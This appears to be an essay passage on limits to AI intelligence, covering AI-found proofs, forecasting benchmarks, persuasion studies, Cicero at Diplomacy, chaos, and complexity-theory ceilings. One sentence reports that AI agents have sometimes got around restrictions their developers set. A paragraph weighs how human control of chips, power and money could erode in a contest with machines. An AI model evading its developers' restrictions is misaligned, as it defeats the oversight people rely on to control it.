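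People can usually follow a proof they couldn't have found. Xu Yue (2026), a Chinese science journalist, reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the 3-SAT proof impossible to read, and that experts had to help produce a clearer one. Within days of its publication, two other researchers posted simpler proofs. AI has already outsmarted people in parts of mathematics, in the first sense of the word, but people have so far been able to learn from it.

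### Where the answer is harder to score

A computer can check a proof, but nobody can check a business strategy until years later, if at all. The evidence on research judgement, from METR's tests and the NeurIPS experiment, is much less impressive than the evidence on mathematics.

Forecasting falls in between, because forecasts can eventually be checked. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the probabilities that people and models assign to future events. In late 2025, the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of the best model. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. So the best models may now forecast about as well as the best people, which would make them useful but not infallible.

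AI had caught up with ordinary people at persuasion by 2025. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a political or social question online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a winner. GPT-4 is now a very old model. But these were short conversations between strangers with little at stake, and changing a stranger's opinion on a school dress code is much easier than persuading a bank manager to hand over the keys to the vault.

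Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, is a good test of strategy against people. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. It had to win people's cooperation as well as calculate its moves. Outside games, AI agents have sometimes found ways around restrictions their developers had set.

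None of this comes close to machines' lead in Go or in parts of mathematics. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with known answers, but they can't run millions of wars or company mergers to find out which plans work. A machine might be able to apply skills from subjects where it can practise, as people do. If it can't, it might solve problems that no person can and still be only average at politics.

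### Ceilings on intelligence

Some limits apply to any mind. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because correct play leads to a draw. A perfect chess player left with only a king will lose to any competent amateur who has a king and a queen. Intelligence helps less in a contest that starts with a large imbalance, and people would initially own the chips, the power stations and the bank accounts. That advantage would shrink as people handed more of the work to machines.

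Chaotic systems limit prediction because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise make the forecast useful for only 20 days longer, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Reasoning alone can't supply the missing measurements, reveal an opponent's hidden card, or establish whether an untested drug damages the liver. A cleverer machine would choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would still have to run them.

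Ord complains that people often assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then imagine the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He lists several places where it might stop sooner:

- The machines might reach the best performance possible with the matter and energy available. The Sun is one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and expanding to the others would be slow.
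- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same chips.
- The training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
- The first machines may have flaws that stall the process before it reaches any of these limits, for example if the systems become too complicated to improve.

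An intelligence explosion that started from a different kind of AI might therefore end at a different level. If neural networks or missing data set the ceiling, machines could become superhuman at mathematics but remain unremarkable at running a country. Ord's list doesn't include the height of any ceiling, but results in Go and mathematics show that the ceilings in those fields are above the level of the best people.

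### Problems that are hard for everyone

Walsh also argued that computational complexity would limit even a rapidly improving machine. On some problems, the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that better hardware hardly helps. If a program solves a 3-SAT puzzle by trying every combination of true and false values, each added variable doubles the work. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more variables in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

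The month Walsh's paper appeared, Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers were unlikely to disprove the leading assumptions about hard problems in the near future. One of his examples, a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved ten years later along with the ordinary version. AI has since proved another, the unique games conjecture.

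The refutation weakens one kind of evidence for Walsh's view. In notes from two years earlier, published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch wrote that one reason to think such problems have no fast solution was that many people had looked for one and failed. He added that this wasn't mathematical evidence. Their failure is evidence of what people can do, and weaker evidence of what a better mathematician would find.

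But the new method for 3-SAT takes nothing like the difficulty away. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that for *n* switches its running time grows roughly as:

2^(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*))

The exponent still grows almost as fast as *n*. With logarithms to base 2 and any constant factor ignored, it falls to half of *n* only when the number of switches has 78 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the methods engineers already use. The algorithm also does not help with other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

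The larger question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but three billion users form more than 10^2,200 groups of that size, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. The P versus NP question was still open in December 2026. Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon, though he admits he once failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs by now.

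AI has meanwhile proved that some limits are real. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The formulas differ only in some minus signs. A computer can work out the determinant quickly, but the proof shows that the work required for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

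Another result may set a limit on AI, since neural networks spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. With the method taught in schools, doubling the number of rows and columns takes eight times as much work. In October, OpenAI found a method that takes about 4.8 times as much. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that a month later OpenAI proved that no method of the same general kind can do better. Gasarch had never considered that someone might prove this. The limit probably won't matter soon, because methods like these tend to be faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses.

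Walsh is right that a superintelligence would face problems it couldn't solve. But he concedes the main difficulty with his argument: these results mostly concern the worst cases, whereas AI usually relies on methods that work well enough in practice. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, yet programs have beaten the world's best players since the 1990s. The same limits also apply to people. Even if there is no quick way to find a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a machine might find a group of 200 while people were still looking for one of 50.
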